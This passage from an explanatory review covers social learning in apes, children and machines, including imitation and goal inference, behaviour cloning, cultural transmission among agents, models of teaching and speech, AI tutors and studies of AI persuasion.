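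Apes raised by people provide the most direct test of what upbringing can do. *Imitative learning of actions on objects by children, chimpanzees, and enculturated chimpanzees* (Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Kruger, 1993) compared three chimpanzees raised in a human-like environment, three raised mainly by their mothers, and 16 children aged 18 or 30 months. The researchers showed them 16 new objects and ways of using them. The chimpanzees raised among people copied new actions about as well as the children, while those raised by their mothers copied much less. Two days later, the chimpanzees raised among people did better than all the other groups.

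Six chimpanzees are too few to settle the matter, but the result counts against the view that apes completely lack the mechanisms for imitation. It fits Heyes's account better, since chimpanzees copied well or badly depending on who had raised them. It is also consistent with Herrmann's finding that sanctuary apes did badly at social learning, because those apes had human carers but weren't raised as human children are.

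Upbringing doesn't explain the whole difference, though. People have raised several chimpanzees alongside their own children, and none has acquired a full language or routinely taught others. Children must have something that lets them learn more from the same surroundings. Heyes would say this is mainly a stronger interest in people and a better ability to learn, which is close to the "learning to learn" that Dennett and Lambert thought most promising. Tomasello would say it is a motive to share goals and attention.

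These answers are more similar than they seem, because an infant who finds people unusually interesting will share attention with them more often and have more chances to learn what they are doing. To separate the two, researchers would have to know whether the motive to share attention comes before that experience or develops from it. They can't determine this from Herrmann's battery, because by two and a half a child already has both the motive and the experience.

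## How far can machines learn by working out what another agent was trying to do?

An engineer who wants a machine to learn from others has to decide what it should learn from them. In *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022) explain that a learner can copy a demonstrator's actions, or infer how much she values each action as a means to an end, what rewards she is after, or what she believes about the world. Copying actions takes the least computation, but copied actions are useful in few situations. Inferring rewards or beliefs takes more, but the learner can use that knowledge in other situations and combine it with what it already knows. Wu and colleagues think people learn so well from others because they can switch between these strategies and pass information from one to another.

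### A detour of six steps

Suppose a demonstrator walks from a gate to a well. The direct path takes two steps, but she goes round and takes six.

| What the learner takes from her | What it does at the gate | A way to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Repeats the six steps | Behaviour cloning |
| Values | Favours the steps she took wherever it crosses her route | A bonus for actions it has seen her take |
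| Goal | Walks two steps to the well | Inverse reinforcement learning, then planning |
| Beliefs | Suspects a danger on the direct path and avoids it from any direction | Inverse planning with beliefs |

The emulator, which takes only the goal, saves four steps if the detour was pointless. But there may be a pit on the direct path that the learner can't see, and falling in would cost it 20 steps. If p is the probability of a pit, then:

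cost of copying = 6

expected cost of emulating = 2 + 20p

The two are equal when p is 4/20, or 0.2, so copying pays if a pit is more likely than that.

How likely a pit is depends on who took the detour. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.1 that there is a pit. A local who knows the path would go round with probability 0.9 if there were a pit and 0.1 if there weren't, perhaps for the view. After seeing her go round, the learner should raise its estimate to 0.5. Emulating her by taking the direct path would then take 12 steps on average, so the learner should copy her detour. A visitor who knows nothing about the pit is equally likely to go round whether or not it is there. Her detour leaves the estimate at 0.1, and the direct path is the better choice because it would take 4 steps on average. A cloner would copy the detour in both cases, while an emulator that infers only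 the destination would take the direct path in both.

### Training a cloner and an emulator

Behaviour cloning is the simpler method. Developers record what the demonstrator saw and did at each moment, and a network learns to give a high probability to the action she took:

loss = −average of log P(demonstrator's action | situation)

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives each of the demonstrator's actions a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives them 0.9. Networks learn to label photographs in the same way, and a cloner never has to act while it learns. When it does act, a mistake can take it into a situation the demonstrator never encountered, and the recordings don't show what to do there. If each step carries a 1% chance of such a mistake, the chance of making one within 100 steps is 63%. In a common remedy called DAgger, the network acts, the demonstrator says what she would have done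 in the situations it reached, and her answers are added to the training data.

In a version of inverse reinforcement learning that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, the developer lists features that might matter, such as the number of steps and the number of muddy squares, and the program looks for a weight for each. It guesses the weights, plans as an agent with those weights would, and compares the result with the demonstrations:

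change in a feature's weight ∝ demonstrator's count − planner's count

Suppose a walker takes 12 steps and avoids all mud, while the planner, which so far penalizes only steps, takes 8 steps and crosses 3 muddy squares. Subtracting the planner's counts from the walker's gives −3 for mud and +4 for steps, so the program increases the penalty for mud and reduces the penalty for steps. It then plans again and repeats the adjustment until the counts match. Planning this many times takes a lot of computation, but the learner can use the finished weights in a park where it has never seen anyone walk.

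The program's conclusion depends on its list of features. If the list includes only steps, the program sees that the demonstrator at the well takes 6 and the planner takes 2, so it can only conclude that she hardly minds walking, or even likes it. A learner that adopted this reward would dawdle. This is again the problem of separating goals from poor planning, but here the real reason may also be missing from the list.

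### The brake light

A machine that learns by copying actions can perform worse when it has more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. A network trained without the dashboard in view has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

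De Haan and colleagues found the same effect in six comparisons. In five simple control tasks and video games, they added an indicator of the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. The networks predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. The sixth comparison, from earlier work by Dequan Wang and colleagues, involved driving in a realistic video game. A cloner that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, though both varied a lot). So a developer can't tell from a cloner's accuracy on recordings whether it has learned why the demonstrator acted.

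To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act while ignoring any chosen set of its inputs. They then let it act with different inputs switched off and kept the combination that earned the most reward. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible combinations, so they estimated from a sample of trials how much each input helped. On two control tasks, the method identified the true causes within tens of trials. It has to act in the world or consult the expert, because recordings alone are generally not enough to tell which of two things that always occur together is the cause.

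Someone who already knows which cue is misleading doesn't need such trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers the case where the cue is the previous action. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so a cloner can score well by repeating the previous action. It may then stop at a red light and never start moving again. Because the paper's method targets this one cue, it can learn from recordings alone.

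Other remedies get the missing information from the human. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. It may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then reach for the wrong place when somebody moves the bowl. *CIVIL* lets the teacher mark the objects that matter and describe them in words. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human was looking, since people tend to look at what they are responding to.

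A machine that learns people's goals instead of their actions can still mistake features that accompany what people want for what they want. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes how researchers trained programs on three robot tasks to infer a reward from people's preferences between pairs of movements. The programs made this mistake even after a large number of comparisons. Demonstrations that people designed to teach made learning faster but didn't prevent the mistake.

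### Noticing an expert

Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both begin with demonstrations that somebody selected. People and animals also have to notice for themselves when someone nearby is skilled. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs would learn to do this just by sharing a world with experts.

The agents moved around a grid with three identical-looking goals and had to visit them in a hidden order. They earned 1 point for the first goal they visited and for each correct one after it, and lost 1.5 points for each wrong one. Experts moved around the same grid, turning from red to blue as they collected points and back to red after a mistake. Novices earned no points for behaving like an expert.

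With ordinary reinforcement learning, every novice learned to touch one goal and then stop, whether or not experts were present. Basic reinforcement learning scales each adjustment by the reward that follows, so a novice that gets no reward learns nothing, even if an expert has just shown it the solution.

Ndousse and colleagues then gave the novices a second task, predicting what they would see next. A novice can only do this well if it anticipates where the expert will go, so the novices now learned from watching even when they earned no points. Most of them ended up scoring higher than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed once the order was clear. They could also follow new experts through a maze and two other unfamiliar settings, where cloned agents did worse than the experts they had copied.

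But novices that always trained alongside experts came to depend on them and got worse at finding the order alone. When one novice switched to 75% solo and 25% shared episodes, it kept both abilities, and it did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

### Remembering what the expert did

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the task into a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground and obstacles. Their agent had to remember a route after the expert had left. They defined a score for how much it learned from the expert:

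transmission = ½ × (score with expert throughout − score alone) / expert's score + ½ × (score with expert for the first half − score alone) / expert's score

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. If the agent can only follow, it scores 20 when the expert stays and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so transmission is 0.75. If it also remembers the route, it scores 20 both times and transmission is 1.

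During training in a small world with four goals, the agent first wandered, then learned to follow a scripted expert, and then to remember what the expert had done. Later, its transmission score fell back towards 0 while its points kept rising, because it no longer needed the expert. It had learned to test possible orders for itself, and it then ran the correct circuit more efficiently than the expert did. An agent that never met an expert learned to avoid the goals. Following the expert therefore helped the first agent reach the point where it could learn alone. A low transmission score isn't enough to show this kind of independence, though, because an agent that had learned nothing could also score low.

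The agent needed a memory, an expert that came and went unpredictably, and an extra training task of estimating where the expert was. It scored nothing without the memory, the expert or the extra task. The extra task also identified the other agent for the network during training. In the beetle-and-leaf problem from *Artificial Empathy*, the machine has to discover for itself which thing in the world is the other agent.

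An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), rules out the possibility that an expert's presence merely encouraged the agent. Each world had two equally good solutions, because visiting the goals in reverse order earned the same reward. The agent consistently chose the one the expert had shown. It also followed recordings of human players, although it had trained only with scripted experts.

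Ndousse and colleagues trained agents that learn quickly from others but never had to work out what an expert wanted. Expert and novice earned points in the same way, so following a competent expert was a good idea. The researchers left the case of experts with different goals to future work.

### How much can a learner gain without reading minds?

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) took this further by simulating learners that could not represent anyone's goals or beliefs. Each learner searched for rewards of different sizes in a 10-by-10 grid with walls. An expert was present for the first ten rounds and absent for the last ten.

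Some learners favoured moves that brought them closer to the expert. Others added a bonus to the value of any action they saw the expert take, then made their own choice. Half of each group learned only which actions had been rewarded. The other half also built a map of where each action led and used it to simulate practice.

While the expert was present, all of these learners did better than solitary ones, and those that used the bonus did as well as the expert. When the expert left, the performance of the followers without a map collapsed to below that of similar learners that had always been alone. The followers with a map kept improving and finished ahead of all the others. Their maps also resembled the expert's more closely than a solitary learner's did, especially near the rewards. Following the expert led them to spend their time in the places that mattered, and they learned about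 those places themselves, without any direct transfer from the expert's map.

This result bears on the three candidates that Dennett and Lambert proposed. Crudely following another agent was ruinous for one learner and the best strategy for another, and the difference came from a general ability to model the surroundings. Keßler and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why copying useless steps pays off better for people than for chimpanzees, if people rely more on planning. That is speculative, since the learners were simulated and the evidence on planning in apes is thin. The experiment also didn't include a learner that infers goals, so it can't show how much better one would have done.

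*Learning from other minds*, a review of reinforcement-learning models of social learning, argues that these models underestimate people, who can draw flexible conclusions from a single observation. In the detour to the well, for example, Keßler's bonus would make a learner favour the six steps, but the learner would not suspect a pit or avoid the same square when approaching from the other side.

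If inferring goals takes more effort than copying, we might expect people to do it only when the reward is large enough. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025) tested this with 226 people in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*. They adapted the task with slot machines and coloured tokens into a fishing game, in which a mentor chose between boats. In half the blocks, the valuable fish was worth ten times as much.

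As in the earlier study, people mixed goal inference with copying the mentor's last choice, but the higher stakes had no detectable effect on how much they relied on each. They may not find goal inference demanding, at least in a task this simple. The simulations that Levy and colleagues used to design the task are more useful to an engineer. Inferring the goal had the largest advantage over learning gradually from the mentor's choices when the valuable fish changed every five to ten rounds. Gradual learning did about as well when the valuable fish hardly ever changed, and neither method worked well when it changed constantly.

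### Improving over generations

An expert that already knows the answer limits how far agents can get by learning from it, unless they add something of their own. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) built generations of agents, each learning from the one before. The three tasks were guessing a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals in a hidden order, and looking for the shortest route through a set of cities the agents couldn't fully see.

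In one version of the method, each agent gets several attempts at a new problem. It can watch the best agent of the previous generation almost constantly at first, less in each later attempt, and not at all in the last. The network's connections stay fixed, so an agent passes on only what it has found out about this problem. In the other version, every generation trains a new network from scratch with the old one present.

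Both versions beat a single agent with the same total experience. On the digit task, a network that learned from one earlier generation did better than a single network that trained for as long as five generations. The routes between cities also got shorter from one generation to the next.

Cook and colleagues prepared agents for the first version by training them alongside a guide that could see the answer but made deliberate errors. On the digit task, agents with a very accurate guide later accumulated less because they had come to rely on it and explored too little. Agents whose guide made too many errors didn't learn to use others at all. A cloner, by contrast, generally does better with better demonstrations.

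Some of the advantage in the second version may come from starting over. Networks that train for a long time tend to settle early on a mediocre solution, and resetting part of a single network also improved its score. Combining resets with generations worked better than either alone, so the presence of the previous generation seems to help too. But the agents didn't have to find a good teacher, since the researchers picked the best one in each generation.

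### Do language models only pass on culture?

Language models learn from people on a much larger scale. They are first trained to predict the next word, which is behaviour cloning with writers as the demonstrators. In 2023 the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that such a model is a cultural technology, like writing or a library. It passes on what people have discovered, whereas a child also discovers things by testing her ideas against the world.

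In one test, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. The ruler is the object most people associate with a compass, but only the teapot works. Language models were about as good as people at recognising which objects go together, but worse than children and adults at choosing the useful one. GPT-4 came closest to human performance. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

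Gopnik has kept to the broader argument. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compared large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise information from many people. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) returns to the contrast with children through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, travellers claim to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. In earlier talks about AI, Gopnik compared the villagers to the people who write the training text and rate the models' answers.

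One reply is that a machine can outperform everyone it copies. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes from one another. If 40% of them find the good move and the rest split evenly among ten bad ones, a network that always plays the most common move will always play the good one. But this only removes errors, and it doesn't help in positions where most players make the same mistake.

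A stronger reply is that developers no longer train these models by imitation alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, began as a model trained on text. It then improved by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, with rewards for correct answers but no worked solutions to learn from. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying a method from 1969 twice.

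Researchers disagree about how much training with rewards adds to what a model can already do. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with rewards. This suggests that the rewards mostly made models better at selecting solutions they could already produce. But a team at Nvidia trained a model for longer and found that it could solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

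Even on the less favourable reading, AlphaEvolve's result was new, and people also innovate by producing many ideas and keeping the good ones. So "imitation more than innovation" fits a model trained only to predict text much better than it fits one that also learns from checked attempts. Gopnik's point is stronger where no program can do the checking. Engineers had to define what counted as an improvement for AlphaEvolve and write the code to measure it, whereas a toddler who drops spoons from a high chair chooses her own question and sees for herself what happens.

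### Failed attempts, other bodies and bad teachers

The infants in Meltzoff's experiment completed an action they had only seen fail. Machines can also work out a goal from imperfect attempts, but they need more help, such as repeated or ranked demonstrations. In 2008 Adam Coates, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng recorded a pilot flying the same stunts with a model helicopter several times, never perfectly. Their program treated every flight as a flawed attempt at one intended path, estimated that path, and flew it as well as the pilot or better. In 2019 Daniel Brown and colleagues published a method that learns from poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It finds a reward that fits the ranking, then tries to earn more of that reward than the best demonstration did. In some video games and simulated movement tasks, it scored more than twice as high as any demonstration.

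Both methods depend on information that the infants didn't have. The helicopter program averaged over attempts that all came close, and Brown's method needed somebody to rank the demonstrations. An infant who sees a hand slip off a dumbbell has no ranking and no near success to learn from. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of planners with limited foresight is closer to the infant's situation, but the observer has to know the possible goals in advance.

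A learner also has to translate what it sees into movements of its own body, which researchers call the correspondence problem. The problem is mild for Bhoopchand's agent, which controls a figure much like the expert's, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't copy a human hand finger by finger. Emulation avoids part of this problem, because a robot that has inferred the goal, such as putting a cup on a shelf, can use whatever grip it has.

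V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video how scenes change, and from less than 62 hours of robot recordings how a robot arm's movements affect them. To move an object, it receives a picture of the desired result, predicts the outcomes of many possible movements, and starts the one whose predicted outcome looks most like the picture. This resembles emulation, but a person supplies the goal, so the model doesn't have to do the hardest part, which is working out what the goal is.

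In December 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a more direct form of transfer. It trained a robot's network on recordings of human hands, treating them as data from another kind of robot. This helped little when the network had already learned from only a narrow range of robots and tasks. When the range was wide enough, the human recordings nearly doubled the network's performance in situations that only humans had demonstrated. The network seems to have learned to represent hands and grippers similarly, but it still learned only which movements to make, not why a person might make them.

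Researchers have mostly decided for the learner whom to learn from. Ndousse's experts changed colour when they did well, and Levy's participants knew that their mentor was always right. *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that estimates both the task and the demonstrator, including choices and rewards that the model did not observe. Such a learner could in principle tell the local at the well from the visitor. It would need to judge competence separately for each subject, since someone who knows every path in the village may know little about its mushrooms.

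Knowing when to copy a demonstrator's exact method is harder still. None of the experiments with artificial agents described here made a learner choose between a demonstrator's odd route and a shorter one of its own. Horner and Whiten's puzzle boxes suggest how to test this. An agent should leave out the useless step if it can see inside the box. If it can't, it should copy the step from someone who knows the box but not from someone who is guessing. The agent would also have to consider how bad a mistake would be. If falling into the pit set it back 400 steps instead of 20, copying would be the better choice whenever the chance of falling in was above 0.01. An agent can rarely estimate so small a probability by watching, but a demonstrator who can talk could settle the question by saying why she went round.

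## What does it take to explain something to a particular listener?

Tessler, Goodman and Frank pointed out in *Avoiding frostbite* (2017), a commentary on the article by Lake and colleagues, that people can use words to convey information that is abstract, hard to observe or dangerous to discover for oneself, such as which plants are poisonous. The commentators also asked 20 people recruited online to play Frostbite for five minutes. The ten who first read a description of the game averaged 2,440 points, and the others averaged 1,333. The groups were tiny, and one reader's score of 7,720 raised the readers' average, but the result agrees with the larger experiment with the manual.

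Every reader got the same description, whatever she already knew about video games. A speaker who knows his listener can leave out what she knows, avoid words she doesn't know, and start with what she has misunderstood. To do this, he needs to estimate how she will interpret each thing he might say.

### Three shapes and four words

The standard mathematical account of how speakers choose what to say is the rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It treats speaking as a kind of planning, in which a speaker chooses words for their effect on a listener.

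Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table. The speaker wants the listener to pick a particular one, and he may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The model starts with a literal listener, who rules out the objects that the word doesn't fit and guesses among the rest. If she hears "blue", she picks the blue square or the blue circle with probability 0.5 each. If she hears "circle", she always picks the blue circle.

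The speaker chooses his word by a formula much like the one for agents in mazes:

P(word | object) ∝ exp(α × (log P(literal listener picks the object | word) − cost of the word))

Here α measures how reliably he picks the best word, as β did for actions. If α is 1 and all words are equally easy to say, he uses each word in proportion to how often it would work. For the blue circle, "circle" works with probability 1 and "blue" with probability 0.5, so he says "circle" with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3. The table gives his choices for all three objects.

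| Object he means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A listener who reasons about the speaker can work backwards with Bayes' rule. If she hears "blue", she compares the probability that he would say it for the blue square, 1/2, with the probability that he would say it for the blue circle, 1/3. Dividing each by their sum gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. She favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". If she thinks he chooses his words more carefully, with α at 3, the square's probability rises to 0.82.

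Now suppose the listener is learning English and doesn't know the word "circle". Hearing it doesn't help her, so she picks the right object with probability 1/3. "Blue" still works half the time, and a speaker who knows this says "blue" with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33), or 0.6. Only his estimate of her vocabulary has changed. If he isn't sure whether she knows "circle", it is more likely to work than "blue" as long as the probability that she knows it is above 1/4. A speaker who never considered her vocabulary would keep saying "circle", which is another case of projection.

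Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which object a speaker meant, and their bets closely matched the model's predictions. But in 2021 Les Sikos and colleagues reported equally good results from a simpler model, in which the listener considers only which objects the word fits and which of those people tend to mention anyway. The formula therefore shows how a considerate speaker and a clever listener could reason, but bets on a single word are weak evidence that people do reason this way.

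### Choosing what to show

A teacher can choose examples in the same way as words. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths set out a model of this in 2014, with one equation for the teacher and one for the learner:

P(teacher shows example | idea) ∝ P(learner infers idea | example)^α

P(learner infers idea | example) ∝ P(teacher shows example | idea) × P(idea)

Each equation depends on the other, so a program can start with a learner who takes examples at face value, then recalculate both equations until the numbers stop changing.

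Suppose a woman shows a child that pressing a button makes a toy light up. The toy may also play music, and the child initially thinks the probability of this is 0.5. If the woman knows that the toy plays music, she could show the light alone, which would leave a learner who takes the demonstration at face value at 0.5, or show both, which would leave no doubt. With α at 1, she shows the light alone with probability 1/3. If the toy only lights up, she can only show the light. A child who sees only the light should therefore think the toy does nothing else with probability 0.75. Two more rounds of the calculation raise this to 0.83 and then 0.88. A stranger who doesn't know the toy might show the light alone in either case, so her demonstration leaves the probability at 0.5.

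*Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) reports that children draw this distinction. When a teacher who claims to know a toy shows them one function, they explore the toy less than when she doesn't know it or is interrupted. They also think less of a teacher who leaves out some of a toy's functions, even if everything she showed them was accurate.

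Children take the learner's knowledge into account when they teach, too. In one experiment, only three of a toy's 20 buttons played music. If the learner knew nothing about the toy, children pressed all 20, because someone who saw only the three working buttons might conclude that every button works. If the learner already knew that most of the buttons did nothing, children pressed just the three that worked.

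Researchers disagree about whether all teaching needs this kind of reasoning. Kline (2015), in *How to learn about teaching*, compares several definitions. Some psychologists say that a teacher must intend the pupil to learn and must recognise what the pupil doesn't know. Many biologists define teaching without referring to minds, and by their definition ants and meerkats teach. An animal teaches, in their view, if it changes its behaviour only when a naive learner is present, gains nothing immediate from the change, and helps the learner to learn.

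Meerkats even adjust the lesson to the pupil. Adults bring dead or disabled scorpions to young pups and live ones to older pups. In 2006 Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe played recordings of older pups' begging calls to groups with young pups. The adults brought more live prey, so they were apparently responding to the sound of the calls and not to what the pups could handle. A teacher can therefore suit a lesson to a learner by following a cue. The experiment with the 20 buttons is better evidence of a model of the learner, because the children adjusted their teaching to what the learner had been told.

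### One language model teaches another

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a language model explain yes-or-no questions to a smaller one. The explanations supplied relevant facts without giving the answer. The smaller model answered 58% of the questions correctly with its own reasoning, and 63% when it read the larger model's explanation of every question.

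The researchers then let the teacher explain only some of the questions, so it had to choose which. It saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help, and used them to predict how confident the student would be in the right answer:

benefit of explaining = predicted confidence with the explanation − predicted confidence without it

Suppose the teacher predicts that its explanation would raise the student's confidence from 0.3 to 0.8 on one question, from 0.9 to 0.95 on another and from 0.1 to 0.15 on a third. The teacher should explain the first, because the student already does well on the second and the explanation would barely help with the third.

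Choosing in this way raised the student's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points when the teacher explained a fifth of the questions, and to 71% when it explained two-fifths. Explaining everything lowered accuracy to 63%, because the teacher was sometimes wrong. Choosing the questions on which the teacher was most confident didn't work, because the teacher's confidence is a poor guide to what the student finds hard. When the student reported its actual confidence, accuracy reached 81%, so the teacher's predictions were useful but could be much better.

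These gains also depended on the teacher having the correct answers. When it had to treat its own answers as correct, explaining a fifth of the questions raised the student's accuracy by only about 2 points, though a much stronger teacher raised its student's accuracy by up to 5.

Saha and colleagues also tried to personalise the teacher's explanations by giving it examples to imitate, which were human explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes. This added about 2 points, and with the stronger teacher the improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). In these experiments, knowing when the student needed help helped more than knowing how to phrase the explanation. However, the models are several generations old, and a current one might be better at fitting its wording to a student.

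The teaching carried over to new questions. After reading ten examples with the teacher's explanations, a student answered about 62% of new questions correctly without help, compared with 59% after ten examples that gave only the answers. But when the teacher used its model of the student to choose the questions where it predicted its explanations would do the most harm, the student's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

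### Machines that teach people

A language model that teaches a smaller version of itself shares most of its student's concepts, but people and machines may have fewer concepts in common. Gweon and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in one game baffled experts, and the program had no way to explain the move to them. A common remedy is to highlight the parts of the input that influenced a decision, but this doesn't help someone who lacks the idea behind the decision. A program that recognises birds would do better to mention wings and feathers than pixels. Where people have no suitable concept, a machine would have to teach them one.

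Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried this with chess in a 2025 study. They looked for ideas in the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game. To find out which ideas could be taught, they tested whether a weaker version of the program could learn each one from example positions. They then showed four grandmasters such positions with AlphaZero's moves, and all four got better at finding its moves in new positions. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is only a first sign that the method works. It also used the weaker program as a stand-in for the human learner.

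Gweon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machines that learn from people. If a man trying to nap tells a cleaning robot "don't do that again", the robot should work out that the noise bothered him and vacuum later, instead of never vacuuming again. Developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and usually treat a rating as a simple reward. A machine that also inferred the rater's reasons and standards could learn more from fewer ratings.

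Two trials published in 2025 tested language models as tutors. Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students at Harvard one topic in a well-run class and another with an AI tutor at home. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor's instructions included worked solutions prepared by the course staff, and students could go at their own pace and ask as many questions as they liked. The trial therefore doesn't show how much the tutor's grasp of each student contributed.

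Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version or without AI. The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with the mistakes students commonly make on each problem. Compared with practising without AI, the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In an exam without AI, the tutoring group did about as well as the group that had practised without AI, but the chatbot group did 17% worse. The teachers' good model of the typical student seems to have prevented the harm without adding any lasting benefit.

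A listener who holds a false belief needs a different explanation from one who lacks a fact. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from answering each person's own evidence and how much from presenting a lot of good arguments.

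### Does a good persuader know the listener?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a language model, and rated it again. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

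| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a further experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI's effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

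The evidence suggests that the AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it made more checkable claims, not because it understood its listeners better. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well. People who said they had relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

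A speaker who doesn't know the listener can compensate by making many claims. Suppose only one claim in 20 would move a particular person. A speaker who picks claims at random has a 46% chance of including at least one that would move her if he makes 12 claims, and an 85% chance if he makes 37. A speaker who knew her well could pick the right one first. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one of several possible explanations, and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. They had also instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, so the experiment doesn't show what it could have done if it had learned more about its listeners. An AI that matches coached champions at their own pace may still model its listeners as well as they do.

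To find out whether a persuader models the listener, researchers need a task in which saying everything fails. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes such a task. A target has to choose among three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The target lacks four of the nine facts about these effects and at first prefers proposal C. The persuader wants it to choose A. Learning two particular facts would make the target prefer A, but learning all four would make it prefer B, so the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal.

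In some games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in others it had to ask. The target was either a program that always chose the best proposal given its information, a person playing an assigned role, or a person with her own opinions. The table gives the percentage of games won by human persuaders and by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Target | People, had to ask | o3, had to ask | People, could see | o3, could see |
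|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| Person in an assigned role | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| Person with her own opinions | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

o3 did well against the program when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it had to ask about them. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. These results resemble those of *SimpleToM*, where models often failed to use a belief until it appeared in the prompt.

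When o3 played against people in assigned roles and wasn't told their state of mind, it asked a question in fewer than half of the games but still won about half. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of these games against the program, had the program received the same information. People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they wanted. They may also have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program stuck with its first choice. People almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so o3 wasn't simply exploiting their mistakes.

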